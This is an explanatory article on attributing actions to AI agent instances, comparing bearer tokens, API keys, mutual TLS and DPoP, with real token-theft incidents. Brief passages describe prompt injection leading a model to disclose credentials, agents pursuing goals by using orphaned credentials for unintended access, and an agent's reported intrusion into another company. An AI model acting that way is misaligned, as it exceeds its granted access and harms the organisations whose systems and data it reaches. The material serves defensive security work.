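# Bearer tokens, proof-of-possession and the identification of AI agents that act

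## What it means to say which agent acted

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or querying a database, and ordinary software carries them out. Most of these actions are requests to another program over a network. The service that receives a request checks a credential, accepts or refuses the request, and writes a log entry. Attribution means establishing from such records who or what performed an action. People need it when an agent leaks data or spends money it shouldn't, because somebody then has to find the agent, stop it and work out who is responsible for it. Engineers designed most of today's credentials to determine whether a request is allowed, and a credential can do that well without identifying who sent the request.

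Karl McGuinness, who drafts proposals for OAuth (a widely used framework for giving one application limited access to another), gives a hypothetical example of this. An enterprise uses planner-agent, an AI agent from a vendor that runs thousands of copies of it. At 14:32 one copy, acting for a user named Alice, reads 80,000 customer records through a records service and sends them to an outside address. Every check passes. Alice has approved the access, the vendor has registered the agent, the credential is genuine and in date, the service's policy allows the read, and the copy has proved that it can use the cryptographic key tied to the credential. Hours later, a system that monitors data leaving the company detects the export.

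From the log, investigators can confirm that the credential was valid, that it belonged to planner-agent, that planner-agent was acting for alice@enterprise.example, that Alice had approved the permission `customers:read`, and that the key was the right one. They cannot find out:

- which of the vendor's running copies made the call
- whether that copy was serving a session Alice had started, or was a background helper that had picked up a stored credential
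- whether another agent had started it, and if so which
- whether the same compromise reaches the agents of the vendor's other customers
- whether they can stop the culprit without shutting down planner-agent for everybody.

The last gap probably does the most harm. In McGuinness's story, the vendor cannot identify the copy from its own logs, and can cut off this one customer only through a coordinated change of credentials, which takes days. McGuinness asks readers whether the story overdramatises a problem that vendors have already solved internally, so it is better to treat it as a worked example than as evidence of how often this happens.

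### Six answers to "who did it?"

Part of the trouble is that the question has several correct answers, and people who ask it do not always want the same one.

| Level | In the incident | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Principal: the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts | Alice | Her account name |
| Registered application | planner-agent, the vendor's product | Its registered name |
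| Agent instance: one running agent | One copy among thousands | No name |
| Sub-agent: an agent that another agent started for a narrower task | Possibly the real culprit | No name, and no sign of whether one existed |
| Model | The language model that chose the action | Nothing |
| Machine or process | A container or other running program on some computer | At most the fingerprint of a key |

People most often confuse the registered application with the agent instance. A registration usually lasts for years, while the copies that run under it may start and stop within minutes. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) is an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's standards. It describes agent platforms that register once and then run many agents at once, one for each user session, task or delegated piece of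 work. A service that handles requests from these agents receives the same name for all of them.

What counts as one instance is less settled than the table suggests. The draft counts a session, a task run or a running program as an agent instance. In the essay that contains the incident, McGuinness uses a narrower definition, in which only the running program is the instance and a session is a link between a user and that program. The choice matters in practice because one program may serve several customers at once, so its name would not identify Alice's session. An agent may also move from one machine to another halfway through a task, so the machine's name would not identify the agent.

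Naming the model narrows things down even less. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, the configured agent and the running workload because two deployments of the same weights share one identity as models, and a single configuration can run as thousands of simultaneous workloads. A platform may also route some of an agent's operations to a model other than the configured one, so an entry that named the configured model could be wrong about which model produced the fatal step, even if it were right about the agent.

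A log can be right at one level and useless at the others. Suppose Alice gives an agent her password and the agent exports a file. The log reads "alice exported customers", which names the correct account. But as *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out, nobody can tell the agent's action from Alice's in any downstream log. An investigator would have no reason to suspect that an agent was involved, let alone ask which one.

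In the reverse case, investigators find the agent at fault but cannot connect it to an accountable person, for instance because several people's agents share one service account. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "principal attribution failure". Otsuka and colleagues cite survey figures in which 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right and 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are secret strings that a program sends with its requests.

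The mismatch between products and running copies predates agents. Microsoft's Office programs use a small set of registrations across millions of devices, so the copies on Alice's laptop and Bob's phone have the same registered name. A single Slack app can serve thousands of workspaces under one name. McGuinness notes that Microsoft and Slack tell the copies apart with their own identifiers, but that those identifiers do not give an outside service a portable way to do the same. Agents make the mismatch a bigger problem because they multiply quickly and start further agents.

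### Keys, signatures and certificates

Most methods of narrowing down the sender use a key pair, two mathematically linked numbers. The holder keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone. The holder uses the private key to compute a signature over a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. A successful check shows that someone able to use the private key signed exactly that message. If ten programs can use the same key, the check does not show which of them signed.

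Someone has to vouch for the connection between a key and a name. An issuer does this by signing a certificate, which states that a given public key belongs to a given name. The name's reliability then depends on how well the issuer checked it and how carefully the holder protects the private key.

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts ordinary web traffic. Under the July 2026 text of the IETF's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the server always authenticates itself, while client authentication is optional. Usually only the server presents a certificate, so planner-agent can verify that it has reached the real records service, but the connection does not identify planner-agent to the service. The agent has to send something else to show that it is allowed access.

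### OAuth and the access token

That something is usually an access token. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, set out the scheme as a replacement for the habit of handing one's password to every application that asked for it. It has four roles. Alice is the resource owner, who can grant access. The planner-agent application is the client. The records service is the resource server. Between them stands an authorization server, which checks the client and issues its tokens. In the incident they would interact roughly like this:

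1. The client sends Alice to the authorization server, where she logs in and approves `customers:read`.
2. The authorization server gives the client a grant, a short-lived credential that represents her approval.
3. The client proves to the authorization server that it is planner-agent, hands over the grant, and receives an access token.
4. The client sends the token to the records service along with its request.
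5. The records service checks the token, returns the records and writes the log entry.

At step 3, the authorization server treats all copies of planner-agent as one client, because it identifies each client by a client identifier, or `client_id`, and every copy uses the same one. Hardt defines a client as an application that makes requests, and says the term implies nothing about how or where the application runs, so a product counts as one client whether it has one copy or five thousand.

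OAuth leaves the format of the token open. Many authorization servers use a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short piece of structured text with a signature attached. Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, standardised its contents. With the names from the incident filled in, the decoded claims might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.enterprise.example",
  "sub": "alice@enterprise.example",
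  "aud": "https://records.enterprise.example",
  "client_id": "planner-agent",
  "scope": "customers:read",
  "iat": 1773066600,
  "exp": 1773070200,
  "jti": "dbe39bf3"
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the authorization server that signed the token. The subject (`sub`) is Alice, the audience (`aud`) is the service that should accept the token, and `scope` lists what she approved. The two long numbers are the times of issue and expiry in seconds since the start of 1970, here 14:30 and 15:30. The last claim, `jti`, is a serial number for the token. A service that logs it can tell that two requests used the same token, but not whether the same copy sent them. In the incident, the token would also carry the fingerprint of the key the copy had to use.

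Before it serves the request, the records service has to confirm that it recognises the issuer, that it is the intended audience, that the signature is valid and that the token has not expired. It then checks the scope. None of these steps involves the agent instance, and the token has no required field for identifying one. The signature comes from the authorization server, not the agent, so it shows only that the server issued these claims and that nobody has altered them since. When no human is involved, Bertocci recommends that `sub` identify the client application, so the token names the product twice and does not name a person.

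### Permission and attribution

Identification, authentication, authorization and attribution are separate activities. Identification gives a party a name, such as `planner-agent`. Authentication checks whether the party using a name is entitled to it. Authorization decides whether that party may do what it asks. Attribution comes later and uses records to determine which party acted. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry separate questions about the first three and cover attribution under auditing and non-repudiation (evidence strong enough to defeat a later denial).

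In the incident, the first three activities all worked under the service's rules, but the actions could be traced only to the product. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for identifiers that establish "which agent did what, on whose behalf, and with what authorisation". The incident's log shows what was done, on whose behalf and with what authorisation, but not which agent did it.

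Whether half the answer is enough depends on its purpose, and it may be enough for a lawyer. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through a corporate form it calls the A-corp. When an A-corp sends a wire transfer, outsiders can check the signature and trace the authority to a human principal without deciding whether "the same" AI persisted from one moment to the next. Avoiding that hard question makes the proposal attractive for assigning liability, but it is much less useful to a security team that has just learned of the export and has to know what to switch off.

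*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent attribution" to mean finding the operator who deployed an agent. According to the paper, this is difficult because the affected service sees the harmful actions and the company hosting the language model has the account records, but neither can easily match its evidence to the other's. When an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face published its account of the attack without knowing which model was behind it, and OpenAI came forward five days later (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

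A more specific answer to the question of which agent acted is not always worth having. Clark and Landau (2011) argued in *Untangling Attribution* that it would be a mistake to redesign the internet to link every packet of data to a person, given that the most serious threat to the United States was data theft from other jurisdictions.

### Two measures of attribution

Attribution comes in degrees, and two measures are enough to compare them. The first is how many parties could have produced the log entry, as far as the investigator can tell. The second is whom the investigator must trust to reduce that number.

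For the 14:32 entry, investigators at the enterprise start with thousands of candidates, all the running copies of planner-agent. The true number is surely smaller. If the vendor keeps Alice's tokens away from copies that work for other people, only the few that work for her remain. If each copy also makes its own key, the fingerprint in the log belongs to exactly one. But the enterprise cannot confirm from the log that the vendor's system works in either of these ways, and it has no list that connects fingerprints to copies.

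Even to start with "Alice" and "planner-agent", investigators have to trust the authorization server to have checked both and the records service to have logged the request faithfully. To learn more, they need the vendor, whose product is under suspicion. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* criticizes conventional logs in general because the party whose behaviour is in question writes, stores and displays the record. The vendor may well be honest, and its records may be the best available, but investigators would still be relying on the vendor's account of itself.

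An identification can therefore be better on one measure and worse on the other. An email from the vendor naming one container cuts the candidates from thousands to one, but the enterprise has only the vendor's word for it. The log alone leaves thousands of candidates, but the enterprise doesn't have to take the vendor's word for what it shows. Building on the incident, McGuinness proposes a token that names the running copy and whatever started it. The log itself would then narrow the candidates to one, but the enterprise would have to trust whoever vouched for that copy, as well as the registration record in which the vendor had endorsed that party.

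## Bearer tokens and API keys: what presenting a secret proves

In the 14:32 incident, the copy of planner-agent had to prove that it could use a particular cryptographic key. Many agents send credentials that require no such proof. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (the OAuth standard RFC 6750; Michael Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that anyone with a copy can use in exactly the same ways, without proving possession of a key.

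### A request and the checks on it

If planner-agent used an ordinary bearer token, its request to the records service would look something like this:

```
GET /customers HTTP/1.1
Host: records.enterprise.example
Authorization: Bearer mF_9.B5f-4.1JqM
```

The string after `Bearer` is the whole credential. If it is a JWT, which would be much longer, the service can check the signature and read the claims itself. If it is a random reference, the service can ask the authorization server whether the token is still active and what it permits. Jones and Hardt define three errors that a service can return when it refuses a request:

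- `invalid_request`: the request is malformed, for instance because it contains the token in two places
- `invalid_token`: the token is malformed or has expired, or the issuer has revoked it
- `insufficient_scope`: the token is good but does not permit this action.

They define no error for a good token from the wrong sender, because under their definition there is no wrong sender.

When a client presents a bearer token, the service learns that the sender had a copy of the token and that the authorization server issued it with certain claims attached. Those claims describe the party that collected the token at 14:30. The request at 14:32 may have come from that party or from anyone who obtained a copy in between. Jones and Hardt write that the client "authenticates" by presenting the token, but that word suggests the service learns more than it does.

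*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, proposes that services take the agent's identity from the `client_id` claim and the user's from `sub`. With a bearer token, a service that does this logs who obtained the token and assumes that the same party sent it. That assumption is usually right, so the logs are useful. It fails when someone shares or steals the token, and these are often the cases investigators care about.

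### API keys and signed tokens

An API key is a simpler kind of bearer credential. A service generates a long random string for a customer, who copies it into the agent's settings. When a request arrives, the service looks up which account the string belongs to. A short-lived signed token differs from an API key in almost every other respect, but presenting either one proves only that the sender has a copy of it.

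| | Static API key | Short-lived signed token |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Typically until somebody replaces it | Usually an hour or less |
| Scope | Often everything the service offers | The permissions and the service listed in the token |
| Claims it carries | None | Issuer, user, client, audience, scope, times, serial number |
| What the service can log | The account that owns the key | The user, the product and the particular token |
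| What the sender has to prove | That it has the string | That it has the string |

*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a NIST draft guide for US federal agencies and their cloud providers, requires nearly the same contents as the example token for Alice, plus the time when the user last logged in. An investigator can learn a little more from the login time about how the token came to exist, but nothing about the program that later sends it.

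In August 2026, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo wrote in NIST's *Back to the Future* that bearer tokens and static API keys "do not prove identity", because any person or service that gets hold of one can use it. They want each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern for agent identity, and note that even the JWT-SVID, a newer credential issued to running software, is a bearer credential.

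The NIST statement is correct about the sender, but it groups together two different kinds of evidence. A signed token is good evidence of who obtained it, while an API key is evidence only of which account it belongs to. If the developer who created the key three years ago has since left the company, it may be impossible to trace the account to a person.

Signed tokens depend on the issuer's signing key, a weak point that API keys lack. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe foreign attackers who used a stolen signing key to forge tokens. The key should not have worked for government systems, but faulty checks let the tokens through, and the attackers took more than 60,000 emails from a single agency. A forger can write any name into the claims, so a log of such requests may be wrong even about who obtained the token.

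### A shared key and a stolen token

Suppose a company runs a thousand agent instances on one API key, and one of them deletes a customer's files. The service's log contains the key's account, the time and perhaps a network address. Every instance had the key, so based on the key alone, any of the thousand could have sent the request, and so could anyone outside the company who has a copy. The company can look up how many instances hold the key, but nobody keeps a list of the outside copies.

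Giving each instance its own token reduces *n* to one. The service can log the token's serial number or a hash of it (a short fingerprint computed from the string), which Kasselman and colleagues prefer to logging the token itself. If the platform has recorded which instance received which token, investigators can match the two lists. This improves attribution without requiring the agents to have their own keys. The company can also cancel one instance's token, whereas cancelling the shared key cuts off all thousand instances. But *m* is still unknown, and investigators now depend on the platform's records of what it issued.

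Theft makes log entries hard to attribute even when only one instance holds the token. Suppose the authorization server issues a one-hour token at 14:30, and at 14:40 a thief copies it from a log file. For the remaining fifty minutes, the service accepts requests from both the agent and the thief, all carrying the same user, product and serial number. If investigators can establish when the theft happened, they can attribute the first ten minutes of entries to the agent. Otherwise, they have to treat the whole hour as suspect.

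Revoking the token at 15:00 would not show who sent the requests between 14:40 and 15:00, and it may not stop either sender immediately. Galluzzo and Regenscheid warn that immediate revocation everywhere is not always possible where services check tokens without consulting the issuer. The thief may also have taken a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a client exchanges for new access tokens. If the thief can use it, the fifty minutes can stretch to days.

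Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggest that agencies consider single-use tokens for high-risk applications. If an agent and a thief both tried to use the same token, the service would refuse the second attempt. The refusal would be a strong sign of theft, but the service still could not tell which one was the thief.

### Where agents expose their credentials

How large *m* is likely to be depends on how many places a credential passes through, and an agent's credentials can pass through a lot of them:

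- Developers often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, markdown files and logs, according to NIST.
- A program that puts a token in a web address exposes it to browser histories and server logs, so Jones and Hardt advise against doing this.
- A language model that has a credential in its prompt may disclose it, for example after reading text in which an attacker has hidden instructions. Kasselman and colleagues therefore forbid giving the model any access to credentials.
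- The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, has a feature for asking the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that the same feature can be used to ask for passwords.
- A tool server, a program that carries out requests for an agent, may forward the agent's token to another service, which then has a working copy. Kasselman and colleagues call this an antipattern as well.
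- Inside a large service, many small programs may pass the token among themselves, and an attacker can find it in a log file or in the memory dump that a crashed program leaves behind.

Fisher and Galluzzo warn that agents pursuing a goal can come across orphaned credentials and use them to gain access that nobody meant them to have. Other agents in the same company, as well as outside thieves, may therefore hold unknown copies of a credential. Where people lend agents their own accounts, the account owner may also be the one presenting the credential.

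### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025 an attacker used stolen OAuth tokens on a large scale. The tokens came from Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales-software company Salesloft. Businesses put Drift on their websites to talk to visitors, and many had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the campaign, found that from at least 8 to 18 August the attacker used the tokens to export large volumes of data, then searched the data for further passwords and keys. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on 20 August.

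One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline from its logs. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account at 22:14 on 12 August with the stolen Drift credential, and spent parts of the next two days listing what the account contained and counting records. At 11:11 on 17 August the attacker returned from a different network address, copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide it. Cloudflare reconstructed the job from other logs. It found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen cases and replaced them all.

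In the 14:32 incident, the log at least named the right product. Here it named the wrong one, because the attacker was working through Drift's connection. Larsen and colleagues told victims to look for unusual activity by the Drift connection user, the account under which the chat agent normally worked. An investigator who relied on the name in those entries would have blamed the chat agent for an export it had nothing to do with.

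Investigators used other evidence to tell the two apart. Larsen and colleagues published twenty network addresses that the attacker had used, eighteen of them exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They also published four user-agent strings, the short descriptions of itself that a program sends to a service. One was `Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0`, an unlikely name for a website chatbot. The attacker also counted every record in an account and deleted an export job half a minute after it finished, which a chat agent has little reason to do.

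This was good evidence, but much of it depended on choices the attacker had made. A sender can put any text in the user-agent string. If the attacker had copied Drift's usual string and sent the requests from Drift's own network, only the pattern of queries would have revealed the theft. Cloudflare did not begin to respond until Salesforce and Salesloft notified it on 23 August, six days after the export. The evidence also did not identify a person. Google's name for the attacker, UNC6395, and Cloudflare's, GRUB1, are both labels for a pattern of activity.

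### Context.ai and Vercel

According to *Vercel × Context.ai Breach, What to Check, What to Rotate* (NewMaxx, 2026), password-stealing software, apparently hidden in a cheat for the game Roblox, infected a computer at Context.ai, a maker of AI office software, in February 2026. The infection led to the theft of OAuth tokens that Context.ai held for its users' Google accounts. One of those users, an employee of the cloud company Vercel, had connected the app to a corporate account. The attacker used that employee's token to take over the account and then moved into Vercel's systems. Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April. In IT Brief New Zealand, Yagub Rahimov, who runs Polygraf AI, compared the case to Drift, saying the attacker had used a valid token exactly as its permissions allowed.

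The public clue was weaker this time. NewMaxx told organisations to search for the client identifier of Context.ai's app. A match would show that somebody in the organisation had connected the app, and the search would find the requests made with the app's tokens. But the thief's requests carry the same identifier as the legitimate ones, so an organisation would again need network addresses or unusual behaviour to tell them apart. NHIMG lists the attacker as unattributed. Someone using the name of the hacking group ShinyHunters claimed the attack, people linked to the group denied it, and a Google analyst suggested that the seller was an impostor.

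Such thefts continued through the year. In November, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported that hackers were harvesting AI access tokens, partly for "LLM-jacking", or running language models on someone else's account.

### The case for bearer tokens

Developers still have good reasons to use bearer tokens. A client only has to copy a string into a request, without creating a key pair, protecting a private key or signing anything. NIST concedes that handing an agent a long-lived key or token is often the fastest way to get a prototype working. Jones and Hardt also designed their method to work with bearer tokens from any source, so almost any client and service can easily support it. These advantages do little for attribution, but they let a company give every agent instance its own token today, without waiting for the services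 it uses to adopt anything new.

Short token lifetimes mainly limit the damage from theft. Jones and Hardt recommended in 2012 that tokens last an hour or less, and Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend the same limit. A thief who copies a token at a random moment can use it for half its lifetime on average, which is thirty minutes for a one-hour token and two and a half minutes for a five-minute one. A shorter lifetime therefore leaves fewer log entries in doubt, but those entries are just as hard to attribute. It achieves very little if the thief can keep reading the file where new tokens appear.

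Audience restriction also works mostly by limiting damage. A token issued for the records service should be useless at the payroll service, so a thief can do less with it and investigators have fewer logs to search. The restriction also helps attribution indirectly. Galluzzo and Regenscheid want services to raise an alert when they receive a token with the wrong audience, and a thief who tries a stolen token at several services may trigger one.

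Network data helps far more because software, unlike a person, usually connects from a fairly fixed range of addresses, as Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) points out. Drift had declared its range before the attack, and so had Gainsight, another Salesforce-connected product whose tokens attackers stole that autumn. A customer could therefore have told Salesforce to refuse Drift's tokens from anywhere else. Okta, which sells identity software, had done so. Its report *The Salesloft incident* (2025) says the attacker tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce account and failed because the request came from an unauthorised address. CyberScoop reported that the same attacker took customer and internal data from Zscaler, another security company it targeted.

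The restriction also helps with attribution, because every accepted request must then have come through the vendor's network. Even without it, investigators can compare addresses if the service logs them. Galluzzo and Regenscheid observe that in many real cases, people detected token compromise only by monitoring account activity and examining logs. They would require identity providers and access-management tools to be able to watch for anomalies in how people and programs use tokens, such as a change of location or device.

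But Okta complains that many online services offer no way to restrict addresses, and it found the restriction hard to set up even for its own staff and software. An attacker who has broken into the vendor's network can also send requests from an approved address. And because thousands of copies of an agent can share an address range, a check that distinguishes Drift from a thief in another data centre can't tell those copies apart. In the planner-agent case, the records service might be able to confirm that the 14:32 request came from the vendor's network. That would rule out most outside thieves, but any of the vendor's running copies could still have sent it. Okta therefore recommends restricting tokens by client as well as by address, with methods such as mutual TLS and DPoP that tie a token to a key.

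## Proof-of-possession: mutual TLS, DPoP and signed requests

A stolen bearer token works because the service cannot tell the thief from the agent. With proof-of-possession, the authorization server writes the fingerprint of a public key into the token, and the service accepts the token only from a sender that can sign with the matching private key. Engineers call this a sender-constrained token. It may still end up in logs, prompts and tool servers, but anyone who finds it there cannot use it without the private key.

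The client signs something to show that it can use the private key. If it signed the same message every time, a thief could copy the signature along with the token, and the signature would itself be a bearer credential. So the client has to sign something new each time. It signs the handshake of a particular connection in mutual TLS, and a description of a particular request in DPoP and HTTP Message Signatures.

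The fingerprint goes into a claim called `cnf`, short for confirmation. If the token is a random reference instead of a JWT, the service receives the same claim when it asks the authorization server about the token. In both cases the service itself must compare the fingerprint with the sender's key.

### Mutual TLS

The older of the two OAuth methods uses the TLS connection itself. Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705), set it out. For planner-agent it would work like this:

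1. One copy of the agent opens a TLS connection to the authorization server. During the handshake, the exchange of messages that sets up the encryption, the server asks for a certificate.
2. The copy sends its certificate in one message and a signature in the next, called CertificateVerify. The signature covers a hash of the handshake up to that point. The server checks it with the public key in the certificate.
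3. The authorization server computes a SHA-256 hash of the certificate and puts it in the token.
4. The copy connects to the records service with the same certificate and signs that handshake as well.
5. The copy sends its request and the token over this connection. The records service gets the certificate from its own TLS software, hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the token.

The new part of the token looks like this in the standard's example, where `x5t#S256` means the SHA-256 thumbprint of an X.509 certificate, the usual kind:

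```
"cnf": {
  "x5t#S256": "bwcK0esc3ACC3DB2Y5_lESsXE8o9ltc05O89jdN-dg2"
}
```

A thief with the token can connect using their own certificate. The handshake succeeds, but the certificate's hash does not match the one bound to the token, so the service has to refuse the request with the error `invalid_token`. If the thief instead presents a copy of the agent's certificate, which is not secret, they cannot produce the CertificateVerify signature, and the handshake fails before the token is sent. Replaying a recorded signature does not help because every handshake contains fresh random values.

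The records service does not have to check who issued the certificate. Campbell and colleagues explain that the authorization server has already dealt with the client's identity, so the client only needs the certificate to prove that it holds a key, and even a self-signed certificate will do. If neither the service nor the authorization server checked the issuer, someone reading the logs later can't rely on a name in the certificate, such as `planner-agent-0417`, because the client could have written anything there.

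How far the hash narrows down the sender depends on how the vendor hands out certificates. In one arrangement the standard describes, each instance of a client makes its own self-signed certificate. This is meant for clients with no credentials of their own at the authorization server, such as phone apps. If planner-agent's copies did the same, each would have its own hash. If the vendor instead installed one certificate on every copy, which the standard also allows, all the tokens would contain the same hash and thousands of possible senders would remain.

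Mutual TLS is also awkward to run. The service must decide whether to ask for a certificate before it receives the token, which arrives only after the handshake. Campbell and colleagues expect most services to require certificates for everything on a host, or to put the protected part on a separate host name or port. Renewing a certificate changes its hash, so the client needs a new token. The same copy of an agent may therefore appear in the logs under several hashes in one week.

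### When a proxy ends the connection

Many services put a proxy, such as a load balancer, between the internet and the program that processes the requests. The proxy accepts the TLS connection, decrypts the request and forwards it over a second connection. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) points out that TLS guarantees who sent a message and that nobody changed it, but only across a single connection. The agent's handshake signature therefore reaches only the proxy.

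The proxy can check the certificate and pass its details to the records service in a header. Campbell and colleagues allow this but leave open how to do it securely. The records service then compares the hash in the token with the details in the header, and has to rely on the proxy to have completed the handshake. If the header carries the certificate's hash, a thief can defeat the protection entirely by copying the hash from a stolen token into the header. This works if the thief can reach the records service directly, or if the proxy lets through a header of the same name from outside.

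*TLS-Session-Bound Access Tokens for OAuth 2.0* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, proposes tying a token to a single TLS connection. The client and the service each use a TLS feature called an exporter to derive the same 32-byte secret value from the handshake. This value is different for every connection. The client puts it in a short proof with a hash of the token and the time, then signs the proof with its certificate's private key. The service checks that the value in the proof matches the one it derived. The client can send the same proof with every request that uses that token on that connection.

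Krishnan and colleagues exclude distant proxies from their proposal because, if a proxy forwarded the exporter value, the token would be bound only to "what a proxy claims" the value was. But they do support a sidecar, a small proxy that runs beside the service and checks the proof before passing the request on. A company that wants this protection therefore has to end its TLS connections next to each service instead of at the edge of its network.

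For companies that can do that, the proposal adds a signed link between a token and a connection, which is useful when one connection carries many people's work. In the draft's example, 100 users of an AI service each have their own token, and all the tokens travel over one connection to another service. The receiving service can already check that each token matches the right certificate if the tokens are ordinary certificate-bound ones, and the proposed proofs also give it a separate signature for each token on that connection.

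Compared with ordinary mutual TLS, the draft seems to add less protection against theft than Krishnan and colleagues suggest. They say that a certificate-bound token remains usable if someone steals both the certificate and the token, but a thief would also need the private key to complete a handshake. With that key, the thief could also open a new connection, derive its exporter value and sign a valid proof for it, as Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of remaining risks.

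The draft reports a working implementation whose source code is not public. In its tests, the service rejected a captured proof sent on a different connection because the exporter values did not match, and one sent from a different host because the signature did not match that host's certificate.

### DPoP: a signature for each request

DPoP (RFC 9449) puts the signature in the request itself, so a proxy can forward it like any other header. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, designed it for cases where mutual TLS is unavailable or inconvenient, such as an application that runs inside a web browser. A copy of planner-agent would use it as follows:

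1. The copy generates a key pair. It doesn't need a certificate.
2. It asks the authorization server for a token and attaches a DPoP proof, a small JWT that contains the public key and that the copy has signed with the private key.
3. The authorization server checks the proof, computes a SHA-256 thumbprint of the public key, and writes it into the token under `cnf` as `jkt`.
4. For every request to the records service, the copy signs a new proof and sends it along with the token.

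At 14:32 the service would receive something like this, with the long proof cut short:

```
GET /customers HTTP/1.1
Host: records.enterprise.example
Authorization: DPoP Kz~8mXK1EalYznwH-LC-1fBAo.4Ljp~zsPE_NeO.gxU
DPoP: eyJ0eXAiOiJkcG9wK2p3dCIs...
```

The decoded proof has a header and a set of claims. The key, token hash and nonce below come from the standard's own examples, and the address and time from the incident:

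```
{
  "typ": "dpop+jwt",
  "alg": "ES256",
  "jwk": {
    "kty": "EC",
    "crv": "P-256",
    "x": "l8tFrhx-34tV3hRICRDY9zCkDlpBhF42UQUfWVAWBFs",
    "y": "9VE4jf_Ok_o64zbTTlcuNJajHmt6v9TDVrU0CdvGRDA"
  }
}
.
{
  "jti": "e1j3V_bKic8-LAEB",
  "htm": "GET",
  "htu": "https://records.enterprise.example/customers",
  "iat": 1773066720,
  "ath": "fUHyO2r2Z3DZ53EsNrWBb0xWXoaNy59IiKCAqksmQEo",
  "nonce": "eyJ7S_zG.eyJH0-Z.HX4w-7v"
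}
```

The `jwk` field holds the public key. Its thumbprint, which should match `cnf.jkt` in the token, is `0ZcOCORZNYy-DWpqq30jZyJGHTN0d2HglBV3uiguA4I`. The claims describe the request:

- `jti` is a serial number for this proof, separate from the token's own serial number.
- `htm` and `htu` are the HTTP method and the address, without any query (the part of an address after a question mark).
- `iat` is the time at which the client says it made the proof, here 14:32.
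- `ath` is a hash of the access token. If one copy uses the same key for Alice's token and Bob's, nobody can take a proof made for one and attach it to the other.
- `nonce` is a value that the service recently gave the client. It appears only if the service uses nonces.

Fett and colleagues list twelve checks, which a service may perform in any order:

1. The request has no more than one DPoP header.
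2. The header contains a single, well-formed JWT.
3. The JWT has all the required claims.
4. Its type is `dpop+jwt`, so nobody can pass off a JWT made for another purpose.
5. Its algorithm is a public-key signature algorithm that the service accepts.
6. The signature is valid for the public key in `jwk`.
7. `jwk` does not contain a private key.
8. `htm` matches the method of the request.
9. `htu` matches its address, ignoring the query.
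10. If the service has supplied a nonce, the proof contains it.
11. The proof is recent enough.
12. `ath` matches the token, and the key in the proof is the one the token names.

The service also checks the token itself, just as it would a bearer token.

### Replaying a stolen token

Suppose a thief copies Alice's token from a log file at 14:40, as in the earlier example. This time the token names a key that the thief does not have. The thief can try several things:

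| What the thief sends | What happens |
|---|---|
| The token and a new proof signed with the thief's own key | Check 12 fails because the token names a different key |
| The token and a new proof that contains the agent's public key | Check 6 fails because the thief cannot sign for that key |
| The token and one of the agent's old proofs, at a different address | Check 9 fails |
| The token and an old proof, at the same address, after the time limit | Check 11 fails |
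| The token and an old proof, at the same address, within the time limit | All twelve checks can pass |
| The token alone, as a bearer token | A service that supports DPoP refuses it, but an older service probably accepts it |

In the first row, which is the ordinary case, the thief's proof passes nearly every check, including the one on the token hash in `ath`, which anyone with the token can compute. It fails only the comparison of keys. In the standard's example of this error, the service replies with a 401 status and the description "Invalid DPoP key binding". The refusal is evidence that someone without the agent's key has the token, whereas theft of a bearer token would have left no trace at this point. If the service logs the refusal, investigators have the time of the attempt and perhaps the thief's network address.

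To close the gap in the fifth row, the service can remember the serial number of every recent proof and refuse any it has already seen. The standard does not require this, and it can be hard when many servers answer at one address without sharing memory, because a thief may reach a server that has not seen the proof. Fett and colleagues therefore want services to accept proofs only for a short time, preferably seconds or minutes.

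The case in the last row is a problem for investigators as well as for security. Under the rules for JWTs, a service should ignore claims it does not recognise, so a service that does not support DPoP will probably treat the token as a bearer token. Fett and colleagues note that this makes it easier to upgrade services one at a time. But it also means that a `cnf` claim in a logged token does not show that the sender proved possession of the key. An investigator also has to find out whether the service was checking proofs at the time.

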